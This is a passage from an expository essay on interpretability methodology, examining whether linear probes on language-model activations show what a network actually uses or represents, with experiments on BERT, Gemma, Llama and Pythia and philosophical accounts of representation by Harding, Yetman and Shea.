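The changes should be differences between real vectors, such as the vector at "men" minus the vector at "man", and should include differences from pairs that vary in other ways. Comparing the directions of w and g can mislead, because they may differ only along directions in which real vectors don't vary. The same problem can arise when comparing two probes.

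A gradient describes only small changes around one vector, and M depends on more than the subject's number, so even a good proxy won't match g perfectly. The gradient is also better used to check proxies than to select them. If a researcher kept only the proxies that agreed with g and then used them to intervene on the same sentences, the selection would already have favoured proxies that affect the verb.

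### The features a truth probe weights most

Tiwari and colleagues made a comparison of this kind for a probe that separates true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary here had 16,384 features:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad w\cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i)$$

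Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how strongly the feature is active. The team ranked the features in two ways. The first ranking used the size of w · dᵢ, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe. The second used the gradient with respect to fᵢ of the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False". The team took the absolute value of this gradient and averaged it over statements on topics such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols. The prompt told the model to answer these statements wrongly.

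The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though that is about 20 times what chance would give. The team then subtracted groups of features from the vector at layer 20. Removing 16 shared features flipped 13 per cent of the model's answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 per cent. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips don't reflect a general breakdown.

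This looks bad for the probe, but a further comparison, with 16 features in every group, changes the picture:

| How the team chose the features | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest alignment with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
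| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The team chose the first group by finding a small set of features that could reproduce the probe's score on real activations. They did not use the model's answers to choose these features, yet these were the features that affected the answers most. Deleting the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1 per cent of answers.

Alignment and gradient do badly alone because neither includes how active a feature is. Subtracting feature i changes the probe's score by the feature's activity times its alignment, fᵢ(w · dᵢ), and changes the model's output by roughly fᵢ times the gradient. A feature with an alignment of 5 that is never active contributes nothing to the probe's score, while one with an alignment of 0.5 and a typical activity of 10 contributes 5. To rank features by sensitivity, researchers should therefore multiply the gradient by the activity.

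It is less clear that the shared features represent truth. In a sample of 800 statements, the model answered "True" to 710 before the ablation, despite being told to answer wrongly. Removing 16 shared features changed 86 of those answers to "False", and only 4 answers changed from "False" to "True". If the model had been using a statement's truth to choose a lie, removing evidence of truth should have made it answer "True" more often. The features may instead make the model more likely to answer with the word "True". Asking for "A" or "B", and swapping what the letters mean half the time, would help to separate these explanations.

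The experiment covers one model, one layer and one dictionary, which reproduces the activations only approximately. The gap between the groups was also smaller when the team ranked the features on half the data and tested them on the other half. In that test, shared features flipped 12.2 per cent of answers and probe-only features flipped 8.5 per cent. The truth probe can still belong to a proxy set, but the result is evidence against assuming that the model relies on the features that line up best with the probe's weights.

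### Why good weights can point away from the signal

Even with no dictionary involved, a probe's weight vector often points somewhere other than the direction in which the two classes differ. Suppose a label y is 1 or −1, n is random noise, and the activation vector is:

$$h = (y + 3n,\; n)$$

On average, the two classes differ only in the first entry, so the signal lies along (1, 0). A probe that used only that entry would often be wrong, because the noise there is three times as large as in the second entry. The weights (1, −3) do much better:

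$$1\cdot(y+3n) - 3\cdot n = y$$

The second entry alone contains no information about y, but it gets the larger weight because the probe uses it to subtract the noise. The cosine similarity between these perfect weights and the signal is about 0.32.

Haufe and colleagues described this effect in 2014 for classifiers trained on brain recordings, and showed how to recover the signal by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the activations. If n has a variance of 1, then in the example:

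$$\begin{pmatrix}10 & 3\\ 3 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ -3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The result is called the activation pattern. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* computed it for 150 probes, covering 25 tasks, three layers and two models. The median cosine similarity between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.23 for Qwen2.5-7B. The pattern was almost the same as the difference between the class averages (median similarity 0.99). This is expected, because the two are exactly proportional for a probe fitted by least squares.

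The weights were also less stable than the patterns. Each probe was trained five times on overlapping sets of questions, and the two most different versions were compared. The median similarity of their weights was 0.82 for Llama and 0.84 for Qwen, against 0.99 for the patterns.

None of this makes the probes worse proxies, because a component that needed y in the example, and could only take a weighted sum, would also do best with the weights (1, −3). Weights that pointed along the signal would give it y + 3n. So a researcher should compare a probe's weights with the weights or gradient of the component that reads the vector, and compare the difference between class averages with what the earlier layers write into that vector. As with the truth probe, the finding rules out only using the weights as a map, in this case of where the signal lies.

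Using the difference between averages instead doesn't guarantee that the network uses the direction. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied BAGEL, a model with separate routes for understanding images and generating them. For each route, they took the difference between the average activations for text and for images, then removed that direction while the model solved text-only problems. Removing the generation direction lowered accuracy on spatial problems by 16.8 percentage points more than on logical ones. Removing the understanding direction had no such selective effect, even though a probe using only that direction reached 0.73 accuracy.

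Still, the second result is weak evidence that BAGEL does not respond to the understanding direction. In the layers that Zhang and colleagues tested, the understanding direction is nearly the same as the direction in which the activations vary most. Removing it may therefore disrupt how BAGEL handles both kinds of problem and hide any selective effect. The result does not settle whether the probe belongs in a proxy set.

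### Reading a component's own weights

For a small enough component, the weights themselves show what it can respond to. Each unit in a transformer's feed-forward layer takes a weighted sum of the incoming vector z, passes it through a fixed function φ, and adds a multiple of another vector to the residual stream:

$$a_u = \varphi(w_u\cdot z), \qquad \text{output} = a_u\, c_u$$

The vector w_u holds the unit's reading weights, and c_u is what the unit writes. A change to z that is perpendicular to w_u does not affect the unit, no matter how well a probe detects it.

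Attention heads allow a similar check. In standard BERT, the value step of one head turns 768 numbers into 64, so at least 704 independent directions in the input have no effect on the step's output. A linear probe trained on the full vector may rely on some of those directions, but a linear proxy for the value step should have access only to the head's 64 values. If no probe succeeds on those values, the probes that succeed on the full vector are not proxies for that step.

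The meaning of a network's weights isn't obvious from their values. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 Small and tried to work out from the weights which words drive each unit. The method averages the layer's input over many contexts for each of 512 common tokens, then finds the tokens whose average input gives the unit the largest weighted sum. This list was right 58.9 per cent of the time about the eight tokens that drove a unit most strongly in separate contexts, compared with 1.6 per cent by chance. Interpreting the same weights through the model's output vocabulary was right only 7 per cent of the time, because the middle layers don't use the same format as the output.

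With a list of 256 tokens, the method did worse than chance. Oskin traces much of this to φ, which in this model is GELU. GELU falls slightly before it rises, so when the weighted sum is below about −0.75, increasing it lowers the activation. About 60 per cent of the weighted sums were in that range. A linear probe can therefore match a unit's weights and still describe its output poorly.

Oskin also built a reader from scratch. The experiment had three conditions:

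1. **Write only.** Add a chosen direction to the residual stream at layer 8, at 10 per cent of the positions in the text, and measure how much this promotes an unrelated target word.
2. **Reader only.** Leave the stream alone, but install a unit at layer 10 that responds to the chosen direction and writes towards the target word.
3. **Both.** Add the direction with the unit in place.

The write alone changed the target's promotion by a factor of 1.1, the reader alone by 1.0, and the two together by 3.5. The largest effect came from a randomly drawn direction, which nothing in the trained model had learned to read.

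A probe at layer 9 could learn to detect that random direction with or without the new unit, because the unit is in a later layer. The probe's accuracy therefore can't show whether it is a proxy for the layers that follow. Those layers have a dedicated way to turn the direction into the target word only when the unit is present. The experiment shows that the choice of component matters even when the vector and the probe stay the same. The original layers may still have responded to the direction, since Oskin measured the effect on only one unrelated word and the write could have affected others.

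Units that the model had learned for itself also responded to directions computed from their own weights. In one case, a write at layer 8 moved the word "around" from 1,116th to 32nd place in the model's predictions. With a single layer-10 unit disabled, the same write moved it only from 981st to 869th, so about 90 per cent of the improvement in rank passed through that unit. Over 12 units, the share was 86 per cent with directions taken from the weights and 55 per cent with directions Oskin estimated from activations. When a component's weights are available, there is little reason to use a probe to estimate the direction it responds to.

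### Readable at layer 8, effective at layer 36

Jiang found that the layer where a direction is easiest to read is often not the layer most sensitive to removing it. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, report a much larger gap for a property that a model must infer from a conversation. They had a version of Llama-3.3-70B play both speakers in 28 dialogues about planning research. They gave each speaker one of four levels of expertise, from high-school student to professor, and instructed it never to state that level.

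The team trained probes to predict the other speaker's level from the activation vector just before a speaker's next turn. Accuracy peaked at 0.79 at layer 8 of 80 and fell to near chance (0.25) by layer 40. A classifier given only surface features, such as sentence length and hedging words, reached 0.32.

To test for an effect, the team chose pairs of dialogues that differed in the partner's level. They added the difference between the two vectors to the vector from the second dialogue, ran the remaining layers, and measured how far a probe at the last layer moved towards the first dialogue:

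$$E = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{second}}}{p_{\text{first}} - p_{\text{second}}}$$

Each p is the probability that the last-layer probe gives to the partner's level in the first dialogue. E is 0 if the change has no effect and 1 if it carries over completely. E was 0.01 at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36 and above 0.90 from layer 40. A random vector of the same length produced no comparable rise.

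There is a simpler explanation for part of this pattern. Adding the difference between two vectors to the second one just gives the first one:

$$h_{\text{second}} + (h_{\text{first}} - h_{\text{second}}) = h_{\text{first}}$$

So the intervention swaps the whole vector. After a swap at layer 8, more than 70 layers can still bring in information from earlier positions, which hold the original dialogue, but almost none can after a swap near the end. We would therefore expect E to rise with depth for nearly any property that the dialogue conveys, whether or not the model starts using that property around layer 36. Comparing with the random vector doesn't rule out this explanation, because we wouldn't expect it to move the probe towards the first dialogue at any layer.

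In Oskin's measurements, changes made early in that 12-layer model kept less of their original direction by the end. The change that reached the end had a similarity of only 0.11 with the direction written before layer 2, compared with 0.33 to 0.81 for directions written before the last layer.

The measure of effect is also doubtful. Probes for the partner's level did little better than chance from layer 40 onwards, so the last-layer probe that measures E would probably fail any reasonable success threshold. Okamoto and Sarti also looked at the model's output and found that late swaps replaced about a third of the five most likely next tokens, but the KL divergence between the output distributions was only around 10⁻⁸. Both results are possible if the tokens that changed already had almost no probability. In that case, no swap at any depth had much effect on the model's next token.

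The early result still shows why the choice of component matters. A researcher who trained probes at layer 8 because accuracy peaks there, and treated everything from that layer to the output as the component reading this one vector, would have chosen badly. Later layers may get the same information from other positions. The layer-8 probes could still be good proxies for a nearer component, such as a head in layer 9, which this experiment didn't test. The low accuracy after layer 40 is also weak evidence that the information is absent there, since the probes had only 56 examples from which to learn weights for 8,192 numbers.

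### Right answers inside wrong ones

A probe conflicts most directly with a network when the probe is right and the network is wrong. Karim and colleagues found this in cases where Qwen2.5-3B chose the wrong candidate word. Their final-layer probe had an accuracy of 0.739 on these cases. The same test about halfway through the network gave only 0.083, so the information reached the position being probed late. In three harder settings, the final-layer probe's accuracy was 0.390, 0.354 and 0.124.

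The team's chance level of 2 per cent assumes a guess among about 50 candidate words. Guessing between the two words that the prompt assigns to its keys would be right about half the time. The figure of 0.739 is above that stricter baseline, but the figure of 0.390, from the same task with twice as much filler, is below it.

Karim and colleagues conclude that the answer is "encoded but not used". Their argument compares the probe's predictions with the single word that the model ranks highest among the candidates. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, object that the model's scores can contain the right answer even when its top choice is wrong. They give an example with two labels, 0 and 1, which are equally common. The final activation is the correct label Z itself, and the model computes two scores from it:

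$$S = (0,\; Z-2)$$

| Correct label | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Model's choice | Probability of label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 12% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 27% |

The model always outputs 0, so its output carries no information about the label and is wrong whenever the correct label is 1. A probe on the final activation is right in all of those cases. By the test that compares a probe with the model's output, the model has therefore ignored a full bit of information about the label.

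But the second score reveals the label perfectly. It is −2 for one label and −1 for the other. The model responds to the activation in the right direction, more than doubling the probability of label 1 when that label is correct, and its only fault is a constant bias towards 0. Adding 1.5 to the second score would correct every error. The information disappears only when the model reduces its two scores to one choice:

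$$H(Z\mid \text{activation}) \le H(Z\mid \text{scores}) \le H(Z\mid \text{choice})$$

A gap between a probe and the model's choice can arise at either of these steps, so to show that the last layer's scores have lost information, a researcher has to compare a decoder of the activation with a decoder of the scores.

Ravulapalli and Chadha ran that comparison on Pythia-1.4B. Each prompt paired six names with six tasks, drawn from a pool of 25, and then asked for one person's task after some distracting text. On 193 prompts that the fully trained model got wrong, the two decoders' losses differed by only 0.007 in favour of the scores, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.17 either way.

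This doesn't show that the scores kept everything. The decoder of the activation was right on 14.0 per cent of those prompts and the decoder of the scores on 18.1 per cent, while guessing among the six tasks in the prompt would give 16.7 per cent. Neither decoder had learned to identify the right task, perhaps because each had only 20 training examples per task and the test prompts used different wording. A second experiment, in which six models tracked the value of a variable through a Python program, is more informative. When the models got the value wrong, probes recovered the right one at rates well above chance, but the probe didn't beat the model's own scores in any of the six.

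The network can also respond to what a probe detects on prompts it gets wrong. In the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed the vector away from the model's answer and towards the probe's. This corrected 174 of 271 errors, while a random push of the same size corrected 21. The push was half as long as the vector, so it may have affected the network in a way that ordinary vectors don't. Even so, if the network did not respond to what the probe detects, this push should have had no more effect than a random one.

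A probe can therefore still be a valid proxy if it is right when the network is wrong. The gap is a problem for a loose definition of the component that reads the vector. If the component ends with the scores, it may have read the vector correctly even though the network chose the wrong word. If it ends with the chosen word, it has discarded information, as any network does when it has to pick one answer. If the probe reliably did better than a good decoder of the scores, that would be evidence against it as a proxy, because it would be using information that the step before the scores doesn't pass on.

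The same check is easy to run on the agreement sentences. Suppose BERT wrongly scores "wave" 1 point higher than "waves" after "the man with the children", and rightly scores it 4 points higher after "the men with the children". If this pattern holds across many pairs of sentences, the later layers have responded correctly to the subject's number, and the error comes from a general preference for "wave".

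## Deciding what the results show about representation

After the interventions, the researcher still has to state what they show. The claim "BERT represents the subject as singular" can mean several things, and good evidence for one meaning may not support another at all.

### Four claims about one vector

Take the vector at "man" in layer 6. Someone might make any of these claims about it, listed from weakest to strongest:

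| Claim | What it requires | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Decodable:** layer-6 vectors at subject nouns carry information about the subject's number | A probe that succeeds on held-out sentences with unfamiliar nouns | The probe was tracking something else, and fails where the two come apart |
| **Extractable:** a given component, such as one attention head in layer 7, could recover the number | A successful probe limited to the component's own inputs and operations | Every successful probe relies on directions that the component discards |
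| **Used:** BERT's choice between "waves" and "wave" depends on this information | Making every proxy uncertain, with other properties steady, evens out the two verb forms | The effect comes from another property, general damage or a normally inactive pathway |
| **Read:** the later layers take this vector to indicate "singular" | The proxies agree on "singular", and moving them all to "plural" makes BERT prefer "wave" | Another proxy favours "plural", or BERT's preference moves the wrong way |

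The last row asks for more than Harding's definition of a reading, because proxies can agree about information that BERT ignores.

If BERT uses the number, the number must be present and extractable, so a convincing intervention can support those two weaker claims even where probes did badly. But the number can be present and extractable without BERT using it.

The erasure experiments by Lasri and colleagues support the claim that the network uses the encoded information. But their result is an average over many sentences, and erasure can't show which value the later layers read from any particular vector.

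Canby and colleagues came closer to showing that BERT's output step reads grammatical number from the final-layer vector at the masked verb. When they pushed these vectors towards the opposite number, the output step almost never chose the right verb. The control condition is the weak point, because the same push also disturbed the number of the other noun.

An ablation that leaves the verb unchanged is poor evidence that BERT does *not* use the number at "man", even if no proxy could read the number correctly afterwards. If another word also carries the subject's number, erasing it at "man" alone may leave the verb unchanged. Yetman compares the problem to a house that burns down after a grease fire and a lightning strike at the same moment. Either would have been enough, so preventing one would not have saved the house, yet both were causes. Because a researcher can rerun the network on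 the same sentence as often as they like, the remedy is to erase each copy separately and then both together.

### Shea's exploitable information

Philosophers disagree about which of these claims justifies the word "representation". Much of the recent debate starts from Nicholas Shea's varitel semantics. On this account, part of a system represents a property if it carries information about the property and that information helps explain how the system succeeds at a task. The system must perform the task robustly as a result of learning or selection.

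Yetman repeats Shea's example of a squirrel that reliably reaches a bird feeder. A purely physical explanation of how it gets there would be different for each set of conditions. We can explain all its successful trips at once by saying that the squirrel represents its goal and the space around it, and we talk about representation in order to give general explanations like this.

What counts as a task for BERT is less obvious. BERT learned to fill in hidden words, and agreement was useful for that, so "choosing the right verb" is a fair candidate. Harding notes that other cases are harder, because many models are trained in two stages with different objectives and then used for tasks that neither stage was aimed at. Harding avoids the problem by letting the researcher stipulate the task.

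Shea also requires that the information be exploitable, and Harding argues that a successful probe shows that it is. A coincidence among the training sentences would not carry over to new ones, and the probe is itself one way to exploit the pattern.

This is a good argument against coincidence, but Shea also wants the correlation to hold for a single reason, and the argument doesn't quite establish that. A probe could succeed by using the ending of the noun in some sentences and a word like "these" in others. It may also track a different property from the one it was trained to detect. Yetman describes how Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to separate true statements from false ones using the activations of a LLaMA model. The probes worked well until the researchers tested them on negated versions of the same statements. Accuracy then fell sharply, in some cases to below chance, which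 showed that the probes had been using a real pattern other than truth.

The argument also leaves open which systems could exploit the information. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt, where you may not be able to follow clues that a clever friend can, but you can surely follow clues that a child can. Yetman therefore takes a small linear probe's success to show that the target network could exploit the information.

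If a simple probe can read a feature from a network's activations, it is reasonable to infer that the network as a whole can read it too. This inference is much less safe for a single component, such as the value step of an attention head, because the component discards most of its input and may lose the information the probe used.

### Yetman's four conditions

Yetman offers an alternative to Harding's three conditions. An internal state represents a feature if it meets all four of these, though Yetman doesn't insist that each is necessary:

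- **Information:** the state carries information about the feature.
- **Exploitability:** the system can make its behaviour depend on the state in a way that fits this information. Someone who can only use a street map to soak up spilled milk isn't exploiting what it shows about the streets.
- **Behaviour:** exploiting the information enables robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in conditions, including changes that never actually happen.
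- **Role:** the state is a working part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour. A map also carries information about the ink at the printing works, but nothing the traveller does depends on the ink, so the map doesn't represent it.

For BERT, Yetman's Information condition is the claim that number is decodable, and Exploitability is close to the claim that it is extractable. Behaviour and Role together make up the claim that number is used, but they also require agreement to survive a change from "with the children" to "behind the parked cars". None of the conditions corresponds to the claim about reading, so they can establish that layer 6 represents number, but not that the vector at "man" indicates "singular".

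Yetman disagrees with Harding on two points. The first is the objection that Harding's conditions apply to only one task at a time.

Harding makes this restriction because philosophers still disagree about whether a language model's internal states can refer to anything in the world without a person to interpret them. Even a proof that they can would not show which features of the world the states represent, so researchers need not wait for one to study representation.

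A further reply draws on Yetman's own treatment of robustness. An earlier study found that BERT, when judging whether one sentence follows from another, often relied on the shortcut of answering yes if the second sentence used only words from the first. The shortcut works on common datasets and fails on ones designed to expose it. Yetman says that whether behaviour based on it is robust depends on the task, the environment and what the researcher is trying to explain. Yetman's account is therefore also relative to tasks, because robustness is, and the disagreement with Harding is smaller than it first appears.

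Part of the objection remains useful as practical advice. If the layer-6 vectors at subject nouns represent number in general, then an intervention that turns "waves" into "wave" should also turn "himself" into "themselves" later in a sentence. Harding's framework can handle this by treating verbs and reflexive pronouns as separate tasks, or by defining one broad task from the start. Researchers who have tested only verbs should say so.

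The second disagreement is over misrepresentation. Harding includes it because it is supposed to explain a network's failures, as correct representation explains its successes. Yetman thinks this is too strong, because someone can get lost with an accurate map by holding it the wrong way round, and a driver who stays on the highways can do perfectly well with a map that is wrong about everything else.

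The condition requires only that error be possible, so these examples don't undermine it. They count against the stronger idea that correct representation always brings success and incorrect representation always brings failure, but Harding says that an incorrect representation will typically, though not always, make performance worse. The highway map is incorrect but happens to do no harm on certain journeys.

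Harding can also answer the point that one map can be used in different ways. In an experiment on BERT, layers 7 to 12 (the traveller) stay fixed and only the vector (the map) changes, so any difference in the output must be due to the vector.

Whether misrepresentation belongs on the list depends on what the researcher is claiming. A researcher can show that BERT uses grammatical number without discussing errors, and Yetman's conditions are enough for that. But "the later layers take this vector to indicate 'singular'" is a claim about content, and it would be odd to make it while denying that the content could ever be wrong for the sentence.

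Philosophers who accept that a system can misrepresent still disagree about which errors count as misrepresentation. Suppose a singular noun coined after training ends in -s, and layers 1 to 6 encode it as plural. Those layers still work as they did at the end of training. Harding would count this as misrepresentation, but notes that some philosophers would not, because nothing inside the system has malfunctioned. An intervention can't settle that dispute, because both sides predict that moving the vector towards "singular" will correct the verb.

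### Properties that never come apart

If every subject in the task is an ordinary noun, singular subjects always take "waves" and plural subjects always take "wave". These examples alone therefore can't show whether the vector at "man" indicates that the subject is singular or that the verb needs an -s.

The two properties have exactly the same labels on these sentences, so a probe trained for one is also a probe for the other, and the two proxy sets are identical. Any intervention that makes all the number proxies uncertain does the same to all the verb-form proxies. No intervention can therefore meet the ablate condition for number without violating the control condition for verb form.

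Sentences with the pronoun "I" can separate a subject's number from the verb form it takes, because "I" is singular but takes "wave". Adding them to the dataset gives the two properties different labels and therefore different probes. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compare this situation to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at the filings, weighing them and picking them up will never reveal a difference, but bringing a magnet near them will. When two properties seem inseparable, the first thing to suspect is that nobody has run a test that could separate them.

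A few separating sentences may not be enough. Suppose the labels differ on 5 per cent of sentences, and a probe for verb form always gives its preferred label a probability of 0.95. If we score this probe as a probe for number, its average loss is

$$0.95 \times 0.074 + 0.05 \times 4.32 \approx 0.29 \text{ bits}$$

even if it gets the verb form right every time. With a success threshold of 0.3 bits, the verb-form probe would count as a proxy for number. The separating sentences need to be common enough in the test set that a probe for the wrong property fails.

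Harding points out that a network may encode two properties in different places even if they are correlated in text. An intervention could then separate the two properties, though ordinary sentences rarely do.

Sometimes every attempt to change one of two properties also changes the other. Harding suggests that there may then be no fact about which of them the vectors represent, which is a stronger claim than that researchers can't tell. Joshi and colleagues claim, more cautiously, that evidence can only narrow the possibilities to a set of explanations that fit it equally well. For example, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method may recover some mixture of the two and never either one alone.

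The stronger conclusion needs evidence from layers 7 to 12 themselves. If those layers respond to a single direction, and that direction tracks number and verb form equally well on every input anyone can construct, then nothing in BERT corresponds to the distinction between the two. Failing to find an intervention that separates them doesn't establish this, because the search may have missed one.

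Shea requires a represented property to help explain success at the task, which can sometimes decide between the candidates. It doesn't in this example, because "the subject is singular" and "the verb needs an -s" explain the choice of "waves" equally well. The results show only that BERT uses the subject's number or something that correlates with it in these sentences.

Finding a correlated property doesn't always show that the original description was wrong, because a state can carry information about one thing by carrying information about another. Yetman gives the example of the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Its activity most directly indicates patterns of light on the retina, but the brain then processes that activity as information about objects.

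### The same argument about the brain

Neuroscientists have had a version of this debate for years. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticise an inference they call the "decoder's dictum", which treats a classifier's ability to decode information from a pattern of neural activity as strong evidence that the pattern represents that information.

The best case for the dictum resembles the case for using probes as proxies. Later brain areas probably combine the signals they receive in a roughly linear way, so a linear classifier is a plausible stand-in for those areas. If the classifier can decode something from the signals, the later areas should be able to as well.

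Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning that they use any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. For example, most cells in area MT respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of the cells in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion at all. Yet in one MRI study, researchers decoded motion with 86 per cent accuracy from the primary visual cortex and only 65 per cent from MT. Anyone judging by accuracy would wrongly pick the primary visual cortex as the area more responsive to motion. Decoding can also miss information that the brain represents. In some face-processing areas of the macaque brain, classifiers could not decode face identity from MRI data, although recordings from single neurons showed that those areas strongly represent it.

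Ritchie and colleagues argue that the dictum isn't justified even when the decoded information predicts behaviour. Information in an early area may predict what a person does only because later areas convert it into a form they can use. *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, also rejects the inference from decoding to representation on conceptual grounds.

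Some neuroscientists define representation by function rather than by what an experimenter can decode. For Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), a pattern of activity represents information if its function is to convey that information to downstream regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. This is very close to Harding's account, with the brain region in place of the activation vector.

A large part of the criticism doesn't apply to BERT. A voxel is more than 2 millimetres across and covers a great many neurons, so a classifier may succeed because of quirks in how the scanner samples the tissue. Nobody is sure why classifiers can decode the orientation of lines from MRI scans of the primary visual cortex. A probe on BERT doesn't have this problem, because it receives exactly the numbers that the next layer receives.

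Probes, like the decoders used in neuroscience, can pick up information that the system doesn't use. They found subject number in networks whose task never required it, as Ritchie and colleagues would predict. But with BERT, a researcher can test whether the network uses the information by changing the vector and running the same sentence again. Neuroscientists can disrupt a brain area with magnetic pulses, but they can't set each neuron's activity to a chosen value, and Yetman notes that they too argue about how to interpret the results.

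Researchers can set any of the 768 entries in a BERT vector to an exact value, such as 0.3, but they can't be as sure of changing the subject's grammatical number and nothing else. That change is as uncertain in BERT as it would be in a brain, because researchers rely on probes to identify which change to the vector is a change in grammatical number.

Ritchie and colleagues suggest looking for a closer match between the structure of the activity and the details of behaviour. In two studies, people responded faster to a stimulus when their brain activity lay further from a classifier's boundary, as a standard psychological model predicts. BERT has no reaction times, but a researcher could check whether it prefers "waves" to "wave" more strongly when the proxies are more confident of "singular". This check would add little work to an intervention but would be a poor substitute for one, because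 an easy sentence might make both the proxies and BERT confident for unrelated reasons.

### Stating results in causal terms

Another response is to stop arguing about representation and report causes and effects. Harding acknowledges that all talk of networks representing things might be misleading. In that case, we could describe BERT's arithmetic and its overall behaviour, but there would be no useful level of description in between.

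Joshi and colleagues don't go that far, but they want researchers to state their claims in the language of causal inference. For each claim, researchers should specify the quantity they are estimating, the interventions that would measure it and the rival explanations that the evidence leaves open. The paper sorts claims using Judea Pearl's "ladder", which runs from associations to the effects of interventions to counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in one particular case. Reporting an association is fine as long as it isn't presented as a claim from higher on the ladder.

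The main example is a model's refusal to answer harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusal from the activations at some layer, the researcher may say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the model represents it there. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may claim that effect for the prompts tested. This doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will hold for new attempts to get around refusal.

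For BERT, the same discipline would produce statements like these:

- A linear probe predicts the subject's number from layer-6 vectors on these sentences.
- Erasing these 48 directions at the noun lowers agreement accuracy by 22 points on sentences from Wikipedia.
- If the vector at "man" had been this other vector, BERT would have preferred "wave" in this sentence.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 47 to 54 per cent used wording that could suggest more than the method supports, depending on how strictly they treated conventional phrases. Language models did most of the annotation and agreed only moderately with each other on these gaps between wording and method. The coding rules also counted "encodes" and "represents" as the strongest level of claim and made no allowance for hedging. The figure therefore measures wording, not how many findings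 are wrong. It is still a fair warning about probing papers, since neither Harding nor Yetman would accept a probe's success as sufficient for representation.

Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for the last statement in the list. BERT always gives the same output for the same sentence and activations, so a researcher can test the statement by substituting the other vector and running the remaining layers. It is harder to justify describing that vector as the old one with only the number changed.

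This is also why causal language can't fully replace talk of content. "Adding this list of 768 numbers makes BERT prefer 'wave'" is purely causal but explains very little. "Moving the vector towards 'plural' makes BERT prefer 'wave'" explains much more, but it depends on some account of which vectors indicate "plural", which Harding's proxies provide. In practice, Harding's tests are already causal claims, with variables named using probes.

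The causal statements are the right default for reporting an experiment because they can be checked as they stand. "BERT represents the subject's number" is worth adding when the researcher is willing to make a prediction beyond the sentences already tested, for example, that the same change to the vector will also affect BERT's choice between "himself" and "themselves".
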